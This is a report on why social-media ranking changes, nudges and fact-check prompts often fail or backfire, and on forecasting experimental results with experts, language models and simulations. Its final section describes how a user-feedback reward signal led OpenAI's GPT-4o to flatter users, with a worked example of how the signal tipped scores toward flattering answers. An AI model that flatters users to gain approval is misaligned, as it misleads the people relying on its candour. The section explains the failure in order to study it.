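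Hall and Madsen compare the effect of the death-count messages on crashes to that of raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 miles per hour. They think the messages distracted drivers from the road. Two other results fit this explanation. The University of Minnesota reports that the increase in crashes did not last beyond campaign weeks, and TheScienceBreaker's *The Dark Side of Nudges* reports that the increase was larger when the sign displayed a larger number of deaths.

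This was a natural experiment in which officials set the schedule rather than assigning weeks at random. Comparing campaign weeks with other weeks removes differences between roads, and a fixed schedule prevents officials from displaying the messages in response to a bad week. But anything else that regularly happened in the same week of the month could bias the result. The link with the size of the number is also hard to interpret, because the count builds up over the year and so varies with the season, as do weather and traffic. A state could resolve both problems by randomly choosing which signs display the count on which days.

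### The credit card nudge that did not reduce debt

British regulators wanted to help people who stay in credit card debt for years. Many of these people automatically pay exactly the minimum each month, which repays debt very slowly. The Financial Conduct Authority considered a rule to discourage this and first tested it in a preregistered field experiment on 40,700 credit cards from a large lender. *The semblance of success in nudging consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, in which the nudge hid the option to pay exactly the minimum automatically. Cardholders could still choose another amount or pay manually.

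Guttman-Kenney and colleagues report that the nudge cut enrolment in automatic minimum payments from 36.9% to 9.6%. After six months, the share of cardholders who paid only the exact minimum was 23% lower in the nudged group than in the control group, but the nudged group's credit card debt was not significantly lower.

The researchers traced the missing benefit to what people did next:

- Many people who set up an automatic payment chose an amount only slightly above the minimum.
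- People with automatic payments made fewer additional payments by hand, which offset some of the increase.
- Fewer people set up automatic payments at all, so more of them missed a payment.

Suppose, for example, that the minimum payment is £25 and the nudge persuades someone to pay £30. Over seven monthly payments they repay an extra £35. If they then skip a £35 manual payment they would otherwise have made, they owe as much as they would have without the nudge. Someone else who would have paid the £25 automatically, but now forgets a month, ends up further behind and may owe a late fee.

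The experiment was large, but it could still have missed a reduction of that size. With the cards divided equally between two groups, a simple comparison would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 SD either side of the estimate. If balances had an SD of £2,000, that would be about £40. The regulator hoped for a large reduction in debt. The result makes one within seven months very unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the nudge left every balance unchanged.

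Debt might fall more over several years. Minimum payments usually shrink as a balance falls, so a fixed payment that starts just above the minimum can end up well above it. But missed payments could accumulate too. The evidence comes almost entirely from one lender, because a second lender stopped after a week of fieldwork, according to the researchers' 2019 presentation.

Some cardholders may not have wanted to pay more, or may not have been able to. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. Hiding the minimum payment changed the options on the form but didn't give people more money to repay their debt.

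## What mechanisms turn a good intention into no effect or the opposite effect?

The credit card nudge changed the choice it targeted, but cardholders' later behaviour cancelled the benefit. A simple sum describes this failure and most of the others:

effect on the goal = (dose × response per unit of dose) + offsetting behaviour + responses of other people and of the ranking system

In the credit card trial, the dose was large, but the response was small and people offset much of it by paying less manually. Any of these terms can produce a null result. A reverse effect occurs when people respond in the wrong direction or when the later terms outweigh the first.

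The multiplication is a simplification, because the response per unit is rarely constant. For instance, Piccardi and colleagues found that adding a few hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing many.

| Mechanism | Sign that sets it apart | Example, and how firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Dose too small | Feeds hardly changed, and the effect is larger where they changed more | Untrustworthy sources on Facebook: the small dose is measured, but heavy users showed no effect either |
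| Substitution | Use of other sources rises as use of the targeted one falls | Chronological feed: measured, with 36% more time on TikTok |
| More intense use of what remains | Engagement per item rises while the number of items falls | Like-minded sources on Facebook: measured, though selection of posts could look the same |
| Reactance | The reverse effect grows with the pressure in a message, even if its information stays the same | Office thermostats: conjecture |
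| Unintended signal | The effect changes with what the message implies, even if the pressure stays the same | Missing fact-check labels: measured in surveys |
| Opposite effects that cancel | Groups named in advance move in opposite directions | Letters about neighbours' energy use: measured |
| Persistence | Switching a change on has an effect that switching it off does not undo | X's ranked feed: measured, but in different people |
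| Proxy failure | The rewarded measure improves while a direct measure of the goal does not | Facebook's 2018 ranking change: internal reports, no published experiment |
| Interference | Untreated people's outcomes depend on how many people around them are treated | Hiding toxic posts: indirect evidence, from participants' own milder posts |

### Too little change, or change that people undo

An intervention can produce a null result because the change was too small or because people respond little to that kind of change. Testing the largest possible change can distinguish the two. Leaving Facebook is close to that maximum, and Arceneaux and colleagues estimated its average effect on well-being at only 0.05 SD. If a milder change to Facebook fails to make people happier, a bigger change of the same kind probably wouldn't help much.

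The dose also depends on whether researchers measure it against the content people see on Facebook or against all the information they get. Nyhan and colleagues cut the like-minded share of content on Facebook by about a third, from 53.7% to 36.2%, but they point out that social media supplies a small fraction of most people's information. If Facebook supplied 10% of someone's political information, that cut would lower the like-minded share of the total by less than two percentage points.

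People can also replace what an intervention removes. Aridor (2025), in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, installed software on participants' Android phones that blocked either Instagram or YouTube, then tracked where their time went. Participants moved some of that time to several other kinds of app, but spent a substantial part of it away from the screen. Substitution therefore seldom cancels a whole change in time use, but it can still cancel a change in exposure if the replacement contains the same material. Nyhan and colleagues checked for this by asking people about the news they got elsewhere, and could rule out a change of more than 0.07 SD in their use of like-minded outlets outside Facebook. Self-reports of news habits are unreliable, but the result does not support the idea that people rebuilt their echo chambers elsewhere.

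The same experiment shows how hard it is to cancel a large cut by using what remains more intensively. For total engagement with like-minded content to stay the same, engagement per item would have to rise by

53.7 ÷ 36.2 − 1 = 48%

A full offset would have required a 55% rise, measured in posts per day rather than share of the feed. The actual rise was smaller, so the offset was partial.

### Pressure and unintended signals

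The psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, proposed in 1966, holds that when people feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose, they want the threatened option more and may act to get it back. The theory predicts a stronger reaction to blunt orders than to suggestions, and a weaker one when people are told that the choice is theirs. Someone who is merely unconvinced would not change their behavior, so evidence of reactance requires a shift in the opposite direction from the one intended.

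Reactance, or resistance to feeling pressured, is a popular explanation for backfires, but the field experiments on feeds, labels and nudges give it little direct support because their designers rarely varied the pressure on its own. The office workers who overrode their thermostats may have done so because they resented the interference or because they were cold. To establish reactance, researchers would have to give people the same information in gentler and pushier wording and ask whether they felt pushed.

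The evidence for unintended signals is better, because researchers have changed the signal and seen the effect change. The sign of approval that stopped frugal households from using more energy is one example. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) cite two more from marketing in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Appeals to buy food that would otherwise be thrown away made shoppers picture waste, which reduced demand. Charity campaigns that suggested a high minimum donation reduced participation, because people felt their contribution mattered less. In each case, recipients drew a conclusion that the message's designers hadn't intended, and they didn't have to resent the message to do so.

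### Averages that hide opposite movements

If an intervention moves half of its recipients by +0.1 SD and the other half by −0.1 SD, the average effect is

(0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × −0.1) = 0

If an intervention raises an outcome by 0.1 SD for half the people and lowers it by 0.1 SD for the other half, the average effect is zero even though everyone has changed. The spread of outcomes would hardly reveal this, because the standard deviation would rise only from 1 to √(1 + 0.1²), or 1.005. But if the researchers knew in advance which people belonged to each half, they could easily detect the difference. With 5,000 people in each arm, the 0.2 SD gap between the effects in the two halves would be five times its standard error. Without that knowledge, they would have to search through subgroups, where some differences would appear by chance.

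Counting how many individuals moved each way is an unreliable way to measure an intervention's effect. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?*, a survey study of young people in China, reports that after one fact-check 41.4% of participants moved in the intended direction, 44.5% did not change and 14.1% moved the wrong way, mostly from uncertainty to belief. Some of that 14.1% would probably have changed their answers without the fact-check. The control group's overall distribution of answers for that story did not change significantly, but it would also have stayed the same if equal numbers of people had switched in each direction.

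### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lasting influence of X's algorithm to the accounts people followed. An intervention can also have a lasting effect on the ranking software itself.

Luo and colleagues studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which 28 celebrities told viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform slightly boosted the ranking of these videos for a random 10% of users between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost stopped once a user had received one video. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

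The treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. The increase in late-night use is a reverse effect in the strict sense. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The published standard errors appear to treat each user's eight days as independent observations, which makes them too small, but the main result would still be far from zero if they were three times as large.

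Luo and colleagues think the ranking software had been showing some people too little celebrity entertainment to estimate whether they liked it. The reminders supplied that information, and the software then chose videos that suited these people better. The researchers compared this explanation's predictions with those of simpler ones. If the videos had persuaded people to stay up, the effect should have faded with the message. If novelty were responsible, people should have spent the extra time watching the reminders themselves. If the ranking had changed, the rest of the feed should have changed for weeks, and it did. The shares of games, anime and sports rose, while those of books, cars and current affairs fell. Viewing of live streams, which this ranking system did not select, stayed the same.

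The increase in use is well established, but the explanation is less certain. The complier estimate implies that a single clip, generally under thirty seconds long, nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw it because of the boost. The changes in the feed are also odd. Celebrity entertainment gained only 1.5% in relative terms during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, while games gained nearly 4% in both periods. If the software had detected a taste for celebrities, we would expect celebrity videos to gain most. People who stay up late may watch more videos about games, in which case the extra use caused part of the change in the feed, rather than the other way around.

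### Rewarding a proxy

Ranking software can only reward what it can count, so a platform that wants good conversations uses comments and reshares as proxies. These proxies are useful as long as they rise and fall with the goal. But when the software selects heavily for them, many of the top-scoring posts will score well for reasons other than good conversation. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

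The standard example is the Facebook update that introduced "meaningful social interactions" as a goal. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that the volume of political posts in people's feeds changed by less than 1% after the update. The paper conjectures that political posts survived because they start arguments, which generate the interactions the update rewarded. The estimate compares the actual volume with a statistical forecast, so other events could have affected it.

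D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism on a purpose-built online platform (*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*). Participants saw a ranked list of news articles, clicked on one and could then "highlight" it, similar to a like or share. A click earned the article one point and a highlight earned it extra points, which moved it up the list for later participants. People with extreme views highlighted more often.

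At the strongest setting, a highlighted click counted as much as 101 ordinary ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 left-wing readers have extreme views and highlight 30% of what they click, while the 80 moderates highlight 5%. With one click each, the extreme readers award an average of 20 × (1 + 0.3 × 100) = 620 points and the moderates 80 × (1 + 0.05 × 100) = 480, so a fifth of the readers award 56% of the points. Personalization makes this worse for the moderates because, in this design, they share a list with the extreme readers on their own side and lose the balancing influence of everyone else.

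In an experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, a ranking that combined strong personalization with a large reward for highlights led people to read more extreme and more polarized news than a neutral ranking did. They tested the two features together and separated them only in simulations. The reward was far larger than the fivefold weight that Facebook reportedly gave emoji reactions. The experiment measured what people chose to read, not whether their opinions changed.

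### Did a request to check facts promote false news?

If readers respond to a dubious article by arguing about it, a ranking system may treat the activity as popularity and show the article to more people. Matias (2023), in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*, tested this fear on r/worldnews, a Reddit discussion group with more than 14 million subscribers. The group's volunteer moderators listed news sites that readers often reported for inaccuracy, including the *Daily Mail*, *The Sun* and the *New York Post*. Whenever someone posted an article from one of them, software randomly chose one of three actions:

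- It did nothing.
- It placed a message at the top of the discussion, asking readers to look for further evidence and link to it.
- It placed the same message with an added sentence, suggesting that readers consider voting the article down.

The analysis covers 1,104 discussions between December 2016 and February 2017. Matias had preregistered a prediction, developed with community members, that the request to check facts would draw more comments and votes and so push unreliable articles up the ranking. They thought the suggestion to vote articles down might dampen that effect.

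Both versions of the message made comments more likely to link to evidence, as they asked (p = 0.003 without the voting suggestion and 0.032 with it). Matias estimates that the fact-checking message could produce 27 more comments with links each day, out of 494. But that estimate assumes that the number of comments stays the same, and discussions averaged 61 comments without a message, 12 with the fact-checking message and 22 with the voting suggestion added. A discussion with 12 comments instead of 61 would contain fewer links in total unless fewer than about 1.3% of comments had links without the message. A few very large discussions may have raised the control group's average, so the true fall in comments could be smaller.

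The predicted promotion did not appear in the preregistered test, which found no significant difference in the highest position each article reached within seven hours. The paper gives p-values of 0.079 and 0.187 in one place, and 0.088 and 0.193 in another. Matias then ran an exploratory analysis of each article's position every four minutes, adjusting for the number of other treated articles in the same ranking. It found that the fact-checking message lowered articles by as many as 25 places out of 300, with the largest effect shortly after the first hour. The first page usually showed fewer than ten articles, so a drop of that size would hide an article from most readers.

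The message most likely affected rank through votes. Reddit's published code ranked posts by their age and by upvotes minus downvotes, and the message lowered articles' vote scores. But this explanation does not account for why the version with the voting suggestion also lowered vote scores yet had no detectable effect on rank. The 25-place estimate is the largest of 105 made after the planned test had failed, so it probably overstates the effect. The analysis also adjusted for whether moderators had removed an article, which the message itself might have influenced. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that the message did not promote articles, as had been feared, than that it demoted them by a large amount.

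The study also did not measure what readers believed. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports experiments in which people asked to check false articles by searching online could become more inclined to believe them. Prompting readers to check articles might therefore improve the ranking but mislead some of the readers who do the checking.

### From a few users to everyone

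Treated and untreated articles on Reddit competed for places in the same list, so pushing one down could lift another. Such interference can make an experiment's estimate larger or smaller than the effect of a full launch.

An experiment underestimates an intervention's effect when treating some people also affects others in the same direction. Suppose a calmer feed lowers a person's hostility by 0.05 SD, and having all their friends on the calmer feed lowers it by another 0.03. Launching the feed to everyone would lower hostility by 0.08 SD, but an experiment that randomizes individuals would show only 0.05, because treated and untreated people have about the same number of treated friends. Luo and colleagues likewise expect that they underestimated their effect, since treated users' behaviour may have altered the software that ranked everyone's videos.

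The estimated effect of an intervention is too large when one group gains what the other loses. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) measured this on Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*. They ran two experiments at once, both of which charged some hosts a higher fee. They assigned listings individually in a quarter of the clusters of similar listings, and assigned whole clusters in the rest. With individual assignment, the fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. With cluster assignment, the estimated reduction was 19.76% smaller, at about 0.28. This is probably because guests who avoided a treated listing could book an untreated one nearby, which they could not do if every host paid the fee.

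Randomizing whole groups helps because most of a person's friends, or a listing's competitors, then receive the same treatment, as they would after a launch. Some influence still crosses between groups, so Holtz and colleagues describe their figure as a minimum. The method also costs a great deal of statistical power, because people in the same group resemble one another. The effective sample size is

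number of people ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

With 10,000 people in 100 groups of 100 and a within-group correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size falls to about 1,700. A confidence interval of ±0.04 SD would widen to about ±0.10 SD, too wide to detect most of the effects on polarization found so far.

Some outcomes, such as whether left-wing and right-wing news outlets share any readers, are properties of the whole network, so an experiment that compares individual users cannot measure them. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated a chronological feed for Italian Twitter and found that it would make audiences overlap more. The Facebook experiment could not have detected this change, which has so far been shown only in a model.

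Publishers' incentives are even harder to test, because a publisher has no reason to change its style for the few users in an experiment. A platform could instead randomly choose which publishers to reward for constructive posts, then compare what the two groups write. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) recommends randomly assigning creators when a platform wants to evaluate software that promotes their work. The publishers would still compete for the same readers, so the rewarded ones would gain a larger audience than they would if everyone received the reward.

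## Can experts, language models or simulations predict the result in advance?

Experiments that randomize whole groups of users or publishers are expensive, so reliable forecasts of their results would be valuable. A platform choosing between ten ranking systems needs to know which will work best, a regulator weighing costs against benefits needs to know how large the effect will be, and anyone worried about backfire needs to know whether the intervention will help or harm. Experts can often rank treatments that differ a lot, but they usually expect much larger effects than the experiments find. There is little evidence that experts or language models can predict when an intervention will backfire.

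### Ranking treatments

Experts did best on an artificial task. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), DellaVigna and Pope analyzed the scores of 9,861 online workers who pressed "a" and "b" alternately for ten minutes. Each worker saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which varied features such as the rate of pay, donations to charity and comparisons with other people. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the average scores for three versions and asked them to predict the other 15.

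The experts' average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the actual scores and was off by an average of 94 points, about 5% of the average score. It also correctly ranked the six versions that offered workers no money for themselves. The chance of doing this by random guessing is 1 in 720.

Individual experts were much less accurate, with an average error of 169 points, and 96% of them did worse than the average forecast. Averaging helps because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. Averaging just five experts' forecasts cut the error to 114 points. Senior and highly cited experts did no better than the others, and neither did those who had published on the topic, but past accuracy was a better guide. DellaVigna and Pope used it, along with signs of effort and confidence, to pick the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, and that group beat the experts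 by 15%.

Lay online workers ranked the treatments as well as the experts did. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the forecasts with the order of the results, was about 0.4 for a typical individual in either group. When each group's forecasts were averaged, it was 0.83 for the experts and 0.95 for the online workers. Many online workers expected scores that were too low for every treatment, which made their forecasts of the scores less accurate but didn't affect the order.

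*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) tested predictions in a more realistic setting, a field experiment with dozens of four-week programmes to get gym members to exercise more. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. The most effective one gave people tiny rewards for returning after a missed workout. Timmerman Report's *Beware of the expert fallacy but don't fall into the cynicism trap* (2022) quotes a passage reporting "no robust correlations" between predicted and actual effects.

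The gym programmes were probably harder to rank because they were more alike. The key-pressing treatments ranged from no extra pay to 10 cents per 100 points, whereas the gym programmes that worked raised visits by 9% to 27%. When true effects are close together, chance error in the measured results limits how well anyone can predict their order. If the true effects vary as much as the chance error, even perfect forecasts would correlate with the measured results at only √(1/2), or about 0.71. Rival ranking systems may be more like the gym programmes than the key-pressing treatments in how close their effects are. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for example, could not establish which of its five rankers was best.

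Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, studied a problem closer to the ones platforms face. They collected 14,076 forecasts about a 32,059-person experiment that tested ways to reduce hostility between the parties, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Academics and practitioners both predicted the results better than the public did. Academics were better at recognizing which interventions would fail, and practitioners at recognizing which would succeed.

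Which kind of expert is more useful depends on what happens after the forecast. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed interventions work. An expert who recognizes 80% of the successes and 50% of the failures would approve 16 interventions that work and 40 that don't. An expert who recognizes 50% of the successes and 80% of the failures would approve 10 that work and 16 that don't. If a cheap trial comes next, the first expert is better because the trial will filter out the failures. If the platform launches whatever the expert approves, the second may be safer.

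### Predicting how large the effect will be

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared forecasts from several earlier studies with their results. The last column of this table is the average forecast divided by the actual effect.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecasters | Average forecast | Actual effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week from a programme | 90 practitioners | 2.5 | About 0.17 | 15 |
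| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from text messages | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Percentage-point effect of 14 nudge-unit trials | 237 behavioural scientists | 4.98 | 1.61 | 3.1 |
| Points lost when payment for key-pressing came two weeks late | 213 economists | 71 | 25 | 2.8 |

Timmerman Report gives a lower figure for the gym study, with forecasts "9.1 times too optimistic". That figure covers professors as well as practitioners. An error of either size would ruin any cost-benefit calculation based on the forecasts.

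Bowen then compared the experts with a rule that always predicts no effect. The rule had a much smaller average squared error in all three studies of interventions: 0.03 against 6.02 for gym visits, 4.80 against 64.24 for vaccinations and 7.48 against 54.59 for the nudge-unit trials. Large squared errors often come from a few wild guesses, which averaging would tame. But averaging cannot remove an error that most forecasters share. The squared error of an average forecast is at least

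(average forecast − average effect)²

Bowen estimates the shared error for gym visits at 2.32 visits. Even the average forecast would therefore have had a squared error of at least 5.4, compared with 0.03 for the rule. The same calculation gives at least 5.8 for vaccinations and 11.4 for the nudge-unit trials. These two figures also favour the rule, but they are too uncertain to be conclusive.

Predicting zero keeps errors small when most effects are small, but it can't help anyone choose an intervention. Two extra vaccinations per 100 people could easily justify the cost of a text message. A better approach is to collect forecasts and shrink them towards zero, though it is hard to know by how much, since the ratios in the table run from about 2 to 15.

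Experience with the same kind of trial seems to help. DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 forecasters to predict the average effect across all the nudge units' trials, which was 1.4 percentage points. The median forecast was 5 points among researchers who had never run a field experiment, 3.5 among those who had run at least five, and 1.95 among people who worked in nudge units. But the nudge-unit staff were less accurate about the published academic trials, where they expected an average of 3.3 points and the actual figure was 8.7. Bowen analyzed the forecasts for individual trials and found no significant difference between experience groups. Even the most experienced forecasters overestimated the effects by 2.2 points.

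*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers a much wider collection of studies, with 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects on a website where researchers post their experiments for others to predict. In the 66 projects with results, forecasters also overestimated effects on average, though the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. A later version of the paper shows how to combine forecasts by shrinking them and giving more weight to people with a good record.

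### Predicting whether an intervention will backfire

A forecast can be close to the truth in one condition and still get the direction of the effect wrong. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) gives the example of a failed forecast for a field experiment published in 2019. Researchers handed in "lost" wallets containing different amounts of money and counted how many people contacted the owner.

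| | No money | $13 | $94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction of the share returned | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| Actual share returned | 39% | 57% | 66% |

The economists predicted the exact return rate for the wallets with the most money, but they expected money to make people slightly less honest. It made them much more honest, so a policy based on the forecast would have backfired.

Some designers of the experiments on feeds and labels also failed to find the effects they had predicted, including Guess and colleagues for chronological feeds, Matias for fact-checking requests and Wang and colleagues for AI labels. Designers got the direction of some effects wrong, even though they knew their experiments best. Others were predicted correctly, such as that removing reshares would leave people knowing less. These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often designers predict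 correctly.

The accuracy of predictions should also be compared with a base rate, the share of interventions that work. *Experiment Estimation Study*, by the website design company GoodUI, compared 1,391 guesses with the results of 13 A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons of two versions of a web page. People tended to overestimate the improvement. The new version did better in 10 of the 13 tests, so someone who always predicted an improvement would have been right about the direction 77% of the time but would have missed every reversal. The sample of tests is tiny, and the tests a company chooses for a forecasting exercise may not resemble its usual ones.

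Reversals matter most to a platform, and they are the hardest cases to test a forecaster on. If 5% of interventions cause harm, a study of 100 interventions contains about five harmful ones. A forecaster could miss all of them and still predict the direction of the effect correctly 95% of the time.

### Language models as forecasters

Researchers use language models to forecast experiments in two ways. They can prompt the model to respond as each of many participants and compare the responses between conditions, or they can describe the experiment and prompt it to predict the effect.

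In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used the first method by having GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments. Across 476 effects, simulated and actual results correlated at 0.85, which was at least as good as the correlation for human forecasters. The later journal version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, reports that correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before the model's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling results.

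However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, as human experts do. A correlation doesn't show this, because doubling every forecast leaves it unchanged. Correlations were also lower on a second set of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions at once. GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled forecasts of experts on this set.

Newer models seem better at predicting size. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registration documents of economics studies, almost all of them randomized, and asked directly for the effects. The models had no access to the internet, and each faced only studies whose first results appeared after its reported training cutoff. For 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026, these were the average squared errors, in squared standard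 deviations:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was nearly 50% lower than the zero rule's. Some of the remaining error comes from chance in the experiments, which no forecaster could predict. Where Vivalt could subtract this chance error, Astra's squared error was 62% lower than the zero rule's. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. About 80% of results fell within the models' 80% ranges, and the effects with wider ranges were harder to predict.

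The zero rule beat the experts in Bowen's comparison, but that doesn't show that language models now beat the experts, because the two sets of studies are very different. The zero rule does well when effects are tiny, as most of the gym and nudge-unit effects were. Vivalt's studies covered a wide range of economic interventions, and the zero rule's squared error of 0.040 implies a typical effect of about 0.2 SD. A fair comparison would test experts and models on the same studies.

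Effects of that size are also much larger than those found in most experiments on feeds. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, about twice the 0.027 SD by which Stray and colleagues' rerankers reduced polarization. If a model forecasts an improvement of 0.027 SD and its errors follow a bell curve with a median size of 0.053 SD, the measured result will have the opposite sign more than a third of the time. Errors may well be smaller in large experiments on stable attitudes, where most results are close to zero, but the overall median error doesn't show that a model can tell a helpful feed from a harmful one.

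Vivalt's sample is also a weak test of whether reverse effects can be predicted, because few results or forecasts were negative after she coded every outcome so that positive meant better. Trials that found harm or no effect may also be less likely to produce a paper. A model that predicted modest benefits for most interventions would do well on such a sample.

The evidence on field experiments is mixed. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes an automated system for predicting their outcomes. According to a summary from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, the system was 78% accurate on 276 field experiments from the economics literature but struggled with complex social issues. That accuracy is impressive only if always guessing the most common outcome would have done much worse. The experiments also came from existing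 literature, so the model's training data may have included some of them.

Models did much worse at predicting the results of field experiments in rural Ghana and Sweden that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used models to simulate the participants and compared the simulated vaccination rates with the real ones. Some models were wrong by as much as 75 percentage points, and the effects they predicted varied erratically in sign and size.

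Training models on data from a pilot helped them predict which individuals would get vaccinated, but only in Sweden, where the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccines. Using these predictions made the trial's estimates up to 15% more precise. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, achieved about the same gain with the same questionnaire answers.

A model can predict individual decisions well and still get an intervention's effect wrong. Suppose 60% of people get vaccinated without a message and 62% with one. A model that learns who likes vaccines could predict most people's decisions correctly in both groups, yet miss the two-point effect of the message. If it predicted 61% without the message and 60% with it, each forecast would be within two points of the true rate, but the predicted effect would be −1 point instead of +2. *Statistical realism is not evidence that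 LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) gives this warning in its title.

The two vaccination trials are too few to show that simulating participants always works worse than asking a model for a forecast directly. But a direct forecast can draw on what the model has read about similar trials, including how small their effects usually are. A simulated participant has to respond to the message as a real person would, and researchers can check that only by running the experiment.

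### Simulating a whole platform

Forecasts of individual experiments inherit the limits of those experiments, including their blindness to interference. A simulated platform can show what might happen if everyone's feed changed. Pisani and colleagues, whose simulated chronological feed made audiences on Italian Twitter overlap more, fitted their model to retweets of politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. It works in two steps each month:

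- It estimates which accounts' posts each user sees, based on what similar users retweeted and how often each account posts.
- It estimates how likely the user is to retweet those posts, based on the user's behaviour in the previous month.

The researchers can change the first step to simulate a new ranking system, or the second step to simulate an intervention that changes how people respond.

In 54 of 55 months, the model described users' retweets better than assuming that users would repeat their retweets from the previous month. The exception was March 2020, when Italy went into its first COVID-19 lockdown. The model also tracked changes in the debate as a whole. The correlation between simulated and actual monthly values was 0.86 for the average number of retweets, 0.85 for how widely users spread their attention, and 0.61 for segregation, meaning how far the accounts divided into camps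 with separate audiences.

Pisani and colleagues then simulated several interventions, but few of the predictions have a field result to compare with.

| Simulated prediction, if everyone received the intervention | Field result |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed: 1.5 fewer retweets per user each month | Same direction on Facebook and Instagram, and on X, where the fall was not significant |
| Chronological feed: attention spread more widely, less segregation | None |
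| Videos that teach people to spot manipulation: 1.6 fewer retweets, segregation unchanged | None for the platform as a whole |
| Reminders about accuracy: 0.3 fewer retweets, segregation unchanged | None for the platform as a whole |
| A new ranking: 3.8 more retweets, slightly less segregation | None |

Experiments on individuals have tested the videos and reminders, but the researchers used those results to set up the simulation, so agreement with them would not test it. The only real test, on engagement under a chronological feed, is easy to pass because a random guess would get the direction right half the time. The simulation predicted higher engagement in about a third of months.

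The model also leaves out behaviour that mattered in the field experiments. It assumes that people view as many posts under a chronological feed as before, whereas Facebook users spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. Simulated users can retweet only accounts they had retweeted the month before, so they can't form new connections. Gauthier and colleagues think that following new accounts explains why X's algorithm had a lasting influence. Politicians and news outlets in the model post exactly what they posted in reality, whatever the ranking rewards, so it could not have predicted the shift towards outrage that Facebook's researchers reported after 2018.

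Some researchers instead fill a simulated platform with language-model agents, which could in principle make new connections and change what they post. But Pisani and colleagues describe checking such simulations against the collective behaviour of real users as a central open challenge. In the vaccination trials, realistic individual decisions did not produce realistic effects, which is a reason to be cautious about these simulations too.

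A simulation may be more useful for choosing what to test than for replacing the test. The new ranking in the table came from a search for settings that would improve engagement, attention and segregation together. It showed fewer posts from the most active accounts and gave more weight to what dissimilar users liked. Its gains in attention and segregation were only about a tenth of the chronological feed's, but a platform might be more willing to try it because it didn't reduce engagement. Pisani and colleagues acknowledge that only deployment can show whether real users would respond the same way.

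## Have attempts to align AI models failed in similar ways?

Companies that train AI models also change a complicated system to improve one outcome, and they have run into some of the same trouble. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly to make better use of user feedback. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Laboratory experiments have found other side effects, as well as improvements that did not extend beyond the test used to measure them. A few interventions worked better than their designers expected.

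### How user feedback made ChatGPT flatter people

To build such an update, OpenAI starts with a model trained to predict text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights shape how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

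Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The main signal alone favors the candid answer, but if the two signals are added, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3.

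| Weight on the thumbs data | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
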